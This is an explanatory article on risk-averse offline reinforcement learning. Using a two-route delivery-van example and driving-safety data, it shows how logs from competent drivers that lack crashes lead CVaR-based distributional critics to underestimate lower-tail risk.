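# Risk-averse learning from logged data that contains no catastrophes

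## What does a risk-averse policy learn from logged data?

Risk-averse offline reinforcement learning methods learn how to act from a fixed set of past records, and they rank ways of acting by how badly things can go instead of by how well they go on average. They are most clearly appealing where trial and error is dangerous, as in driving, where a program would crash cars while it learned. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) cites the risk of exploration as the reason for learning only from data that safe policies had already collected. But safe drivers leave records with few crashes or none, so a method that ranks actions by their worst outcomes has little or no data on those outcomes and must get them from another source.

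### States, actions, returns and logs

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The environment then moves to a new state. For a delivery van, the state could include its position, its speed and the traffic ahead, and the actions could include braking, steering and turning off the road. An episode is one complete run, such as a single delivery. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state.

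The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Because traffic and weather vary, one policy followed from one starting point yields a spread of returns. The lowest returns, which are the worst, form the lower tail. A catastrophe, such as a crash, is a rare outcome that reduces the return by far more than ordinary variation does.

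In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience, makes mistakes and corrects them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline form as learning only from previously collected data, and they see uses for it in healthcare, education and robotics. The data form a fixed log, and each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the way of acting that produced the log. In the cases that matter here, it belongs to competent human operators, and the learner usually has only the log entries to infer it from.

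Offline learning also goes beyond imitating the operators. It uses the recorded rewards to find a better policy than theirs, so it may take an action far more often than they did.

### Two routes

Suppose a van can reach its destination by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route returns 10, except that one trip in 2,000 ends in a crash and returns −1,000. The slow route returns 8 and never crashes. The learner knows about the routes only from a log of trips.

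The fast route has the higher mean return, 0.9995 × 10 + 0.0005 × (−1,000) = 9.495, against 8 for the slow route. Over 2,000 trips with one crash, the fast route earns 18,990 and the slow route 16,000, so a large fleet that can absorb the loss can reasonably prefer the fast route. Risk aversion is for an operator who cannot absorb the loss, or who does not want to accept a crash in exchange for a few minutes saved on other trips.

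To express that preference, we can use a route's quantile function, F⁻¹(u). If all possible trips on the route are lined up from worst to best, F⁻¹(u) is the return of the trip a fraction u of the way along the line. More exactly, it is the smallest return x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least u. For the fast route, it is −1,000 for u up to 0.0005 and 10 for larger u. For the slow route, it is 8 for every u.

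One could rank the routes by a single quantile, as the financial measure value-at-risk does. At the 1% quantile, the fast route scores 10 and the slow one 8. The crash has no effect on this comparison, and would have none even if its loss were a million. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, list this insensitivity to the severity of losses among the faults of value-at-risk.

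Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages over the whole of the worst stretch instead. At level α it is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

For the fast route at α = 0.01, the crash contributes 0.0005 × (−1,000) = −0.5 to the integral, and the ordinary trips that make up the rest of the worst 1% contribute 0.0095 × 10 = 0.095. The sum is −0.405, and dividing by 0.01 gives a CVaR of −40.5. The slow route's CVaR is 8, so an agent that knows the true probabilities and maximises CVaR at this level takes the slow route.

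The integral matters more than it may seem to. A tempting shortcut is to find the 1% quantile and average all returns at or below it. On the fast route that quantile is 10, every trip returns 10 or less, and the shortcut gives back the plain mean of 9.495. Acerbi and Tasche show that the common definitions agree when the distribution is continuous and can come apart when it has jumps. A rare crash with a fixed cost is exactly such a jump. (They work with losses, under the name expected shortfall. The formula above keeps the sign so that higher is better.)

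The choice of 0.01 is not doing the work, either. The table gives the true CVaR of both routes at several levels.

| Level α | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain mean) | 9.495 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 7.98 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 8 |
| 0.01 | −40.5 | 8 |
| 0.0005 | −1,000 | 8 |

Anyone who cares about the worst quarter of trips or less should prefer the slow route.

### How a critic and an actor turn a log into choices

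The learner has to estimate all this from the log, using a critic, which is a learned model of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic outputs only the mean return, while a distributional critic outputs the whole distribution, usually as quantiles that are fitted to the rewards and next states in the log.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) built a neural network of this kind in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. It takes a state and a level u between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that quantile for each action. At u = 0.5 it gives the median, and at u = 0.005 it gives a return near the bottom of the distribution. A policy can use the network to maximize CVaR by drawing levels at random between 0 and α, averaging the outputs for each action, and taking the action with the highest average. If the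 critic had learned the true distributions of the two routes, then at α = 0.01 one draw in 20 would fall in the crash region and give −1,000, and the other 19 would give 10. The average is again −40.5.

Comparing actions one by one works when there are only a few. Steering angles and accelerations can take infinitely many values, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added an actor, a second network that outputs an action directly. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the CVaR that the critic computes for its actions. *RAMAC* (2025), a more recent offline method, also computes the CVaR from the critic's quantiles and passes its gradient with respect to the action back into the policy. The actor therefore learns about danger only through the critic's lower quantiles.

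Replacing CVaR with another risk-averse criterion would not change that. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) work with a broad family of criteria. Each is a weighted average of the quantile function, with weights that never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. CVaR is the member that puts equal weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes and none on the rest. If the estimated quantiles omit the crash, no criterion in this family will account for it.

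Many methods, including the one by Armengol Urpí and colleagues, apply CVaR afresh at every step of an episode. Moghimi and Ku also point out that this need not maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, because the worst 10% of continuations from a state halfway through are not the same as the worst 10% of episodes from the start. The two calculations agree when there is only one decision to make, as in the choice of route.

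Risk-averse learning works when the logged data contains bad outcomes. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested it on a simulated car, in a task that resembles the two routes. The car loses 10 points per time step, gains 370 for reaching the goal, and has a 20% chance of a 25-point penalty on every step above a speed limit. A method that maximised the mean accelerated as hard as it could and arrived in 24 steps, with an average score of 79.8 and a CVaR at level 0.1 of 15.6. Their risk-averse learner stayed under the limit and took 33 steps, and both its average and its CVaR were 48.0.

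A rival method in the same test also maximised CVaR, but it assumed that returns follow a bell curve. It underestimated their spread and overestimated the CVaR of driving at full speed, so it drove just like the method with no risk aversion.

The same authors also ran a fully offline experiment, unlike the car experiment, where the learner was not confined to a fixed log. They used a simulated running robot and a log of medium-quality runs. Each step above a threshold speed carried a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty, which represented the robot breaking. The behaviour policy averaged 344, with a CVaR at level 0.1 of 9. The learned policy's average was slightly lower, at 331, but its CVaR was much higher, at 214.

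The penalties in these tests were not rare, though. A fast run of the car spends 13 steps above the limit and incurs 2.6 penalties on average, so almost any log of fast runs would contain some.

### A thousand trips and no crash

Suppose the log holds 500 trips on each route. The fast route crashes once in 2,000 trips, so 500 trips will probably include no crash. If none occurs, the log consists of 500 returns of 10 and 500 returns of 8. This catastrophe-free log also contains no near-misses (events that came close to a catastrophe but that the driver recovered), since every completed fast trip returns exactly 10. A critic that fits these records estimates a CVaR of 10 for the fast route and 8 for the slow route, so the risk-averse agent takes the fast route, which is worse by 48.5 points on the true values. Lowering α does not help, because the estimates are 10 and 8 at every level. The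 slow route's clean record does not help either, because the fast route's record is just as clean. The learned policy takes the fast route on every trip, although the operators took it only half the time.

This is easily confused with the better-known problem of out-of-distribution actions, which are actions that the log seldom or never shows in a given state. If the operators had never driven the fast route, the log would contain no returns for it, and any value that the critic gave it would be guesswork. Murphy treats this as the basic handicap of offline learning, since the consequences of actions that nobody took in a state are unknown and the learner cannot try them.

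Such an action is easy to find when there are few enough states and actions to count. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) defines an empirical behaviour policy as the share of the log's visits to a state in which each action was taken. A share at or near zero means the log has little or no data on that action, and offline methods have several ways to keep a policy from choosing it. In the two-route log, the fast and slow routes each have a share of one half, so no action is missing. The log is instead missing one outcome of the fast route, which counting actions cannot reveal.

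The critic's output alone cannot show whether the log is missing a crash. Dabney and colleagues distinguish intrinsic uncertainty, which is the randomness of the returns, from parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the estimate. A distributional critic models the first. The chance of a crash is part of the fast route's intrinsic uncertainty, but whether 500 trips were enough to reveal it is a matter of parametric uncertainty, which the predicted distribution does not represent. Ma and colleagues likewise note that the learned distribution leaves out the randomness in the dataset, which here means that another 500 trips might have come out differently. A narrow predicted distribution may therefore mean either that an action is safe or that the log is too short, and its shape does not show which.

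Whether a gap in the log counts as a missing action or a missing outcome depends on how much the state describes. Suppose the fast route is dangerous only on ice, and the operators never drove it on icy days. If the state includes the road temperature, taking the fast route on ice is an out-of-distribution action, and a count will flag it. If the state omits the temperature, the log shows the fast route hundreds of times, and the crash is a missing outcome. In longer episodes, a missing outcome can also lead to missing actions. A skid that never happened in the log would carry the van into states where every action is unfamiliar, but the van would already be on the fast route by then.

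## Why do logs from competent operators hold no crashes or near-misses?

The two-route log lacks a crash only by chance. Real logs can also lack crashes because skilled operators avoid dangerous situations or get out of them early, curators remove bad episodes, or companies keep their crash records private. Collecting more trips from the same operators corrects for chance but not for these other causes.

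### How often drivers crash

Naturalistic driving studies record volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors fitted to their own cars. SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program in the United States, recorded more than 3,500 drivers in six states. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* lists about 35 million miles, 5.4 million trips and more than a million hours of video, with 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. That is about one crash per 3,500 trips or 650 hours, and one near-crash per 2,000 trips or 370 hours. A log of 500 such trips would hold 0.14 crashes and 0.25 near-crashes on average, so most logs of that size would hold neither.

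Many of these crashes are minor, because studies of this kind usually count even light contact. Serious ones are much rarer. *VZCrash* (2026), which presents a dataset of commercial vehicle crashes, cites a general US rate of about 117 crashes per 100 million km. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate of about one fatal event per 100 million miles for human drivers.

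| Event | Per million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crash in SHRP 2 | 77 | 12,900 |
| Crash in SHRP 2, including light contacts | 44 | 22,700 |
| Crash at the general US rate | 1.9 | 530,000 |
| Fatal event | 0.01 | 100,000,000 |

A critic estimates outcomes separately for different states, so it has even fewer of these events to learn from in each one. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, notes that several hundred crashes can include very few of a particular kind, such as those in which a tired driver runs off the road.

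Professional fleets also record few unusual situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for such situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of what the filters found, which left 0.03%. The search also covered roadworks and furniture in the road, so near-misses presumably make up an even smaller share.

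### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity makes learning harder even when the data does contain some dangerous events. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, which is the direction in which to change its parameters, and it does so by averaging over samples. Let Y be the contribution of one sample, μ the true gradient, and p the share of samples that are safety-critical. Suppose that the contributions of ordinary samples cancel out on average, and that Y² is on average as large for ordinary samples as for critical ones. Setting every ordinary contribution to zero then leaves the mean at μ but changes the variance per sample:

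All samples: E[Y²] − μ²

Critical samples only: p·E[Y²] − μ²

If a fraction p of samples is critical, an average over all samples has at least 1/p times the variance of an average over only the critical ones. The ordinary samples add noise that swamps the few useful contributions. For example, if one sample in a million is critical, the average over all samples needs at least a million times as many samples to be as precise.

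The first assumption fits Liu and Feng's task, which was training simulated cars to provoke a test vehicle into errors. It fits route choice less well, because ordinary trips also provide information about which route is faster. They say the effect does not strictly depend on either assumption, but the exact factor of 1/p does.

Their theorem also requires critical samples. If a fixed log has none, an estimate based only on critical samples is zero, and reweighting the entries cannot change that. Even where critical samples exist, Liu and Feng report that the usual rebalancing methods handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, while imbalances in driving often exceed a million to 1.

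Safer drivers also produce fewer of the events that a learner needs, so the problem gets worse as driving improves. Liu and Feng make this point about autonomous vehicles, and it applies equally to human operators whose actions are logged.

### Why skill is different from luck

If the fast route has a blind bend that experienced drivers always enter at 30 mph, another 100,000 trips by the same drivers would add 100,000 safe passes at 30 mph but no data on what happens at 50. More trips would help if the log lacks crashes only by chance. At a rate of one crash in 2,000 trips, another 100,000 trips on the fast route would produce about 50 crashes.

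Skill can also hide a danger in states that the operators visit all the time. Suppose every van enters the bend at 30 mph and sometimes meets a queue of stopped cars just past it. The operators brake as soon as they see the queue and crash once in 2,000 trips. A learned policy that brakes half a second later might crash once in 100. Both start in the same state and choose the fast route, but the return also depends on every later action. A million logged trips would therefore give a precise estimate of the operators' crash rate, but not of the learned policy's. With one crash in 100 trips, the fast route's mean return falls from 9.495 to −0.1, so even a risk-neutral agent should take the slow route.

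Evaluating the learned policy instead of the operators' policy requires a critic to estimate the outcomes of late braking, which is out of distribution in these logs.

Among the SHRP 2 drivers, teenagers had about twice as many near-crashes per mile as experienced adults. Skill may help the adults both get into fewer dangerous situations and handle them better, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

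### Recoveries that leave no mark

A good driver sees a child near the kerb, lifts off the accelerator and rolls past slowly. If the driver had reacted a second later, they would have needed to make an emergency stop. The log shows only a small drop in speed and an ordinary return.

Such an event is also hard to find afterwards. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers searched for events by running a dozen trigger algorithms over 5,512,900 trip files, then checked the results by hand. The algorithm with the highest share of valid events flagged strong deceleration along the direction of travel. A driver who eases off early enough sets off no trigger, and the trip goes into the database as normal driving.

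The number of near-misses therefore depends a good deal on how people search for them. Another description of the same study, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes in more than 32 million miles, nearly three times the near-crash rate in the table above. Near-crashes were about 2 to 4 times as common as crashes in the SHRP 2 counts, but 15 times as common in an earlier and much smaller study of 100 cars, according to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005).

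A learner may get no warning from a near-miss in its log. Virginia Tech describes every near-crash as a driver successfully performing an evasive manoeuvre. If the reward measures only travel time and damage, a trip in which a van swerves around a cyclist with inches to spare still has a return of about 10, so the critic values it like an ordinary trip unless someone adds a penalty for the swerve.

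Calculation can recover part of the missing information. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores the danger of each vehicle's recorded motion, using measures such as time to collision, and then scores an imagined version in which the vehicle stays in its lane at constant speed. If the recorded motion is less dangerous than the imagined one by more than a set margin, *RCG* labels the driver's behaviour "safe", meaning that it reduced the danger. This can identify a driver who braked early, because the danger appears in the imagined version. But *RCG* sets the margin so that the safe, neutral and unsafe classes are roughly equal in size. Many "safe" labels therefore probably mark routine adjustments in traffic, and the labels cannot be used to count near-misses.

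### Episodes that curators leave out

Some crashes happen but are removed from the data. A team that wants a program to imitate its drivers has a reason to delete trips that ended badly. If someone later trains a risk-averse policy on the same log, the policy can't learn from those crashes.

There is little direct evidence of how often crashes are deleted from logs. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) says that three widely used driving datasets, nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, provide only safe driving. Stoler and colleagues also say that the Waymo set comes from non-critical driving logs. Neither paper documents anyone deleting crashes, and the rarity of crashes could by itself explain much of their absence.

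The preparation of crash data provides a clearer example of discarding. Stoler and colleagues began with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and kept about 144 scenarios. They dropped videos with poor images, videos with too little footage before the accident, and collisions that nobody could have avoided. This made sense for modeling how drivers behave just before an accident. But dropping the unavoidable collisions would be a serious loss for someone estimating the lower tail, because even a better policy cannot escape them once it is in the situation.

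Curators can also make a log look too dangerous. *nuReasoning* (2026) started from more than 100,000 clips that engineers had already filtered for interest, and 44.3% of the scenario types among them were still normal driving. The final set of 20,000 clips has no normal-driving category, and the paper states that its mix does not reflect natural frequencies. CVaR depends on those frequencies. If a curator kept every crash on the fast route but only one ordinary trip in ten, the crash rate would appear to be about one in 200, and the route's CVaR at level 0.01 would fall from −40.5 to roughly −490.

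### Crash data that companies keep

Companies that develop self-driving cars collect data on dangerous events. They record when a safety driver takes over, search their archives for particular situations and stage accidents on test drives. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 to find out why companies share so little of this data.

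Interviewees worried more about crash data revealing how a company builds its cars than about privacy. The choice of which events to record shows what the company considers dangerous. One interviewee's team, for example, had learned to search for a person lying on the ground as a sign of a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. The format of the data can reveal details of sensors and unreleased prototypes, and the events themselves show where the system fails. Some events also raise questions of legal liability, since many involve drivers who were breaking the law or looking at their phones. Privacy was a smaller concern because most interviewees already blurred faces and thought existing tools could handle the rest.

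The interviewees also saw the data as a competitive advantage that was expensive to build. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Sharing data was difficult even between teams in the same company, and no interviewee reported using outside crash data to design cars.

Sandhaus and colleagues recruited a small, Western sample through personal contacts, which may have favoured people willing to talk about their employers' practices. If so, the wider industry could be more secretive than these interviews suggest.

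Official reports do not supply the missing crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues note that even the most comprehensive datasets of autonomous vehicle crashes omit the exact time of the crash, the speed at impact and the movements that led up to it. Without the movements, nobody can reconstruct from a report the states and actions that offline learning needs. An outside researcher can therefore have a log with no catastrophes while the company that recorded it has a version that includes crashes.

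### Logs that do contain crashes or near-misses

The best-known public driving datasets appear to contain almost no crashes, but sources differ on near-misses. *VZCrash* says nuScenes contains no crashes or other safety-critical events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), which generates artificial crashes from nuScenes scenes, says the dataset contains relatively few safety-critical events.

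Naturalistic driving studies are the clearest counter-example. SHRP 2 recorded thousands of crashes and near-crashes as well as uneventful trips, so researchers can calculate how often each occurs. But its drivers were volunteers aged 16 to 98 who were not selected for skill.

A large enough fleet can also record many crashes even when crashes are rare. *VZCrash* estimates that 100,000 vehicles driving 100 km a day would have around 10 crashes daily. Its dataset covers 73,010 commercial vehicles from 2020 to 2025 and contains almost 190,000 events, of which more than 31,000 are verified crashes. The share of events that are crashes, about one in six, is not the crash rate per trip. The dataset records vehicle dynamics for crash detection, but a driving policy also needs data on what the surrounding traffic was doing.

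Other collections consist of short clips that people gathered because something went wrong:

- The Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology has more than 220,000 dashcam clips of near-accidents. Each shows roughly 10 seconds before the critical moment and 5 seconds after it, according to *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025).
- *SAVeD* (2025) offers 2,119 social media videos of crashes and near-misses involving cars with driver-assistance systems.
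- Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, provide ten sequences of real highway crashes, which they filmed with roadside cameras.

Clips like these show what happens in a crash but leave out ordinary trips, so they cannot show how often a given action leads to a crash. Most of them also lack the vehicle's recorded movements. Stoler and colleagues had to estimate the movements from the video before they could use their 144 crash scenarios.

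## How does a missing catastrophe make the estimated tail too thin?

A log can lack crashes because of luck, skill, editing or secrecy. The effect of luck is the easiest to calculate. If each trip independently has probability p of a crash, a log of n trips contains no crashes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the fast route, with one crash in 2,000 trips and 500 trips in the log, this is 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. Whenever the log contains no crashes, the learner wrongly takes the fast route.

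More data reduces the problem slowly. The chance of a crash-free record is still 37% with 2,000 fast trips and falls to 5% only at about 6,000. A learner with many options needs even more data. If it can choose among 20 fast routes, each with the same crash rate and 6,000 logged trips, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a crash-free record. A risk-averse learner will prefer such a route to those with logged crashes.

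*Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), a tutorial, says that the number of samples CVaR needs grows in inverse proportion to the tail level. At α = 0.01, that suggests some constant times 100 trips. But that is the number needed to see the worst 1% of outcomes, and crashes make up only a twentieth of the fast route's worst 1%, so the number of trips needed to see a crash depends on the crash rate and not on α.

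### Right on average, too mild in most logs

The worst 1% of 500 trips is five trips. If one of them is a crash, the estimated CVaR is (−1,000 + 4 × 10)/5 = −192, and each additional crash lowers it by 202.

| Crashes among 500 fast trips | Share of logs | Estimated CVaR at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 19.5% | −192 |
| 2 | 2.4% | −394 |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | −596 or lower |

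A log of this size holds 0.25 crashes on average, so the average estimate is 10 − 0.25 × 202 = −40.5, which is the true CVaR. (This formula holds only for up to five crashes, but the chance of more is below one in a million.) The median estimate is 10. The estimator therefore has practically no bias, but it is too mild in 78% of logs and far too severe in the rest. The learner has only one log, so it can't average a mild estimate with the severe ones from other logs.

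At more extreme levels, even the average estimate is wrong. At α = 0.0005, the estimate uses only the worst 0.05% of 500 trips, which is a quarter of one trip. A single crash fills that quarter, so the estimate is −1,000 for a log with one or more crashes and 10 for a log with none. The average over all logs is about −213, but the true value is −1,000.

All of this assumes that only chance decides which logs are crash-free. If a curator deletes every trip that ended in a crash, the estimate is 10 in every log, so the average estimate is also 10. Skill can hide an even larger error. The late-braking policy at the blind bend crashes once in 100 trips, so its true CVaR at level 0.01 is −1,000.

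Statisticians have long known that estimates from samples tend to understate risk. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) reviews attempts to correct this bias by resampling, which means drawing many new datasets from the original entries and seeing how the estimate varies. The corrected estimates still tend to be too low because the samples lack extreme scenarios. In the two-route log, which is the limiting case, every resample of the 500 returns of 10 is identical to the original, so the estimated bias and uncertainty are both zero. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, reject plain sample averages for very extreme risks because too few observations lie in the tail, and extrapolate from milder losses instead.

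### What the critic learns from a clean record

A distributional critic does not sort the trips and average the worst five. It fits each quantile by minimising the pinball loss, a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For quantile level u, estimate v and observed return z, the loss is:

u · (z − v) if z is at or above v

(1 − u) · (v − z) if z is below v

At u = 0.005, an estimate one point below a trip's return has a loss of 0.005, and an estimate one point above it has a loss of 0.995. The average loss is lowest when about 0.5% of returns lie below the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.005 quantile.

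If the estimate lies below every return in the data, raising it brings it closer to all of them and the loss falls. The estimate that minimises the loss therefore cannot lie below the lowest return. With 500 returns of 10, this estimate is 10 at every quantile level. If one of the 500 is a crash with a return of −1,000, the estimate is −1,000 for levels below 0.002 and 10 for levels above, and averaging over the worst 1% gives −192 again. Armengol Urpí and colleagues use a variant, the quantile Huber loss, which squares small errors to smooth the gradient near zero. The same limit holds, because raising an estimate that is below all the data still reduces every error.

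The critic can also miss a crash that is in the log. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, study a common design that stores m quantiles for each state, at levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.0025. A single crash in 500 trips affects only levels below 0.002, so all 200 estimates are 10. The critic would need more than 250 quantiles to register that crash, and more than 1,000 to register crashes at the true rate of one in 2,000. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), which introduced such a critic for deep reinforcement learning, describes the number of quantiles as controlling its resolution, including for low-probability events at either end of the distribution. Armengol Urpí and colleagues avoid a fixed lowest level by drawing levels at random between 0 and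 1 during training, although only one draw in 500 falls below 0.002.

### Noisy quantiles and under-coverage

Tail estimates are also poor for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophes. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point to the classical formula for the variance of an estimated quantile. With n samples and density f at the true quantile, the variance is approximately

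u(1 − u) / (n f²)

The numerator shrinks towards the ends of the distribution, but the density usually shrinks faster. Suppose returns on a route vary with travel time and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. From 500 trips, the standard error is 0.06 at the median and 0.17 at the 1% quantile, three times as large.

Somavaji NS and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a speeding car that faces a small chance of failure on each of 50 steps. They simulated 10,000 episodes at failure rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5% per step. As the rate fell, the episode totals clustered near the most common value and few remained in the tail. At 0.5% per step, 78% of episodes contain no failure, yet failures at this rate are still much more common than a crash on the fast route.

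However, the variance formula is of little use for a crash like that one. It assumes a smooth density around the quantile, but the fast route has no returns between −1,000 and 10. A large variance also doesn't show whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

The errors of quantile regression do have a typical direction, towards the middle of the distribution. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for linear models with d input variables and n samples, where d/n is small. They worked with upper quantiles and noted that the result holds symmetrically for lower ones. In a lower tail, the share of outcomes that fall below the estimated u-quantile is not u but approximately

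u + (½ − u) · d/n

With ten samples per variable, about 14% of outcomes fall below the estimated 10% quantile, even when the true quantile is a linear function of the inputs.

The main cause is error in the estimated coefficients, which makes the estimate too high for some inputs and too low for others, by similar amounts. These errors do not cancel out because outcomes become denser towards the middle of the distribution. An estimate that is one point too high therefore adds many more outcomes below it than an estimate that is one point too low removes.

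On six real datasets, Bai and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a bound that 90% of outcomes should stay under. The fully trained networks' bounds held for only 63% to 89% of outcomes, compared with 88.6% to 90.1% for linear models, and the wider network did worse than the narrower one on every dataset. When a linear model has far more variables than samples and fits every data point exactly, its bound holds for about half the outcomes, whichever quantile it was meant to estimate. This is a concern for driving logs, where the exact same state hardly ever occurs twice. A flexible enough network can predict a state's single logged return at every quantile level, which makes the predicted spread zero.

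Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found that quantile regression with 300 samples and 90 variables made errors at more than twice the target rate. They developed corrections that leave out one data point at a time, check whether the left-out outcome falls beyond the estimate, and adjust the fit until this happens at the intended rate. In their experiments, the corrected estimates had nearly the right coverage.

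These corrections would not help with a missing crash, because every left-out trip in a crash-free log is another ordinary trip. Coverage is also the wrong thing to check, since it measures how often returns fall below the estimate, not how far below. The critic correctly puts the fast route's 1% quantile at 10, but the entire error in the CVaR comes from quantile levels below 0.0005.

### Levels that the data hardly constrain

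With n returns from a state, the exact minimiser of the loss is the lowest return at every quantile level below 1/n. A neural network does not minimise the loss exactly, though, and at these levels the loss barely affects its output.

Suppose the critic trains on 500 returns of 10 and draws its levels evenly between 0 and 1. A network that outputs 10 everywhere has a loss of zero. A network that outputs −90 for levels below 0.002 and 10 for the rest has an average loss of only 100 × 0.002²/2 = 0.0002, because the loss barely penalizes underestimates at such low levels. But its CVaR at level 0.01 is −10 instead of 10, so the learner would take the slow route. The choice of route therefore depends on a difference in loss so small that training could easily fail to remove it.

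The true quantile function of the fast route has an even lower loss. It is −1,000 for levels below 0.0005, and its average loss on the crash-free log is 0.00013, so the log provides almost no evidence against the true distribution. But the loss is still lowest for a function that is flat at 10, so better training moves the critic towards that wrong estimate.

In practice, the network's output at these levels will depend on its starting values, its smoothness and when training stops. It might continue a downward slope from higher levels and so produce returns below any in the log. It might equally do this for the slow route, and for either route the lower returns would reflect the shape of the curve, not the chance of a crash.

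A log that contains a crash also leaves a quantile undetermined, at the edge of the crash region. With one crash in 500 trips, every value from −1,000 to 10 minimises the loss at exactly u = 0.002. Rowland and colleagues show that estimates of such a quantile can end up following a random walk over the range of possible values.

Theoretical guarantees do not rule out these problems. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable step sizes, a quantile critic approaches its target at a rate close to 1/√T after T updates. In this analysis, an extreme quantile is pulled more weakly towards its target, but its updates are also less noisy, which partly compensates. The proof requires rewards to have a positive density throughout their range, a condition violated by a gap between ordinary outcomes and a crash. The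 proof also assumes that every update draws a fresh outcome from the environment. An offline learner draws repeatedly from the same log, so extra updates bring it closer to the quantiles of the log rather than the quantiles of outcomes on the road.

### How the gap spreads to earlier states

So far the critic has learned from whole trips. Most critics learn from single transitions instead, through bootstrapping, which means using their own estimates for the next state in place of the rest of the trip. After a transition with reward r, the critic takes its estimated quantiles θ₁, …, θₘ for the next state s′ and forms m targets, r + γθⱼ(s′). It then adjusts each quantile of the current state s by

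θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + η · (uᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ(s))

where η is the step size. If too few targets lie below an estimate, the estimate rises, and if too many do, it falls.

Suppose the fast route runs from the depot through a junction to the blind bend, where all its crashes happen, and the whole return is counted at the end without discounting. If the log holds only safe passes through the bend, the critic's quantiles there are all 10. These become the targets for the junction, so the junction's quantiles are also all 10, and so are the depot's. When the van chooses its route at the depot, it therefore relies on a tail estimated from the safe passes through the bend.

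Bootstrapping can also help, because it pools data from different trips. If 5,500 trips from other streets pass through the same bend, the critic has 6,000 passes to learn from, and the chance that none of them crashed is 5% instead of 78%. A crash on any of those trips can then lower the estimate for the fast route. The critic can combine a traffic jam from one trip with a detour from another and predict a return worse than that of any trip in the log.

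Such combinations can get only so bad. Suppose a critic stores exact estimates for the states and actions in the log. Each target is at least the lowest logged reward, r_min, plus γ times the lowest estimate anywhere, so once training has settled, no estimate can be lower than r_min/(1 − γ). If the worst logged reward is −1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is −100. Ordinary delays can therefore add up to a very bad trip, but not one as bad as a crash with a reward of −1,000. The limit does not cover actions outside the log.

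Each step of bootstrapping can also lose part of a tail that is in the log. For example, suppose a critic has 200 quantiles and 0.4% of the logged passes through a more dangerous bend end in a crash. The lowest quantile level is 0.25%, so the critic's lowest estimate at the bend is −1,000, and this one estimate represents 0.5% of outcomes. One street earlier, only a third of the vans continue to the bend, and the others finish safely with a return of 10. Only 0.17% of the targets for that street are −1,000, which is below the lowest quantile level, so every estimate there is 10, although the street's true CVaR at level 0.01 is −125.

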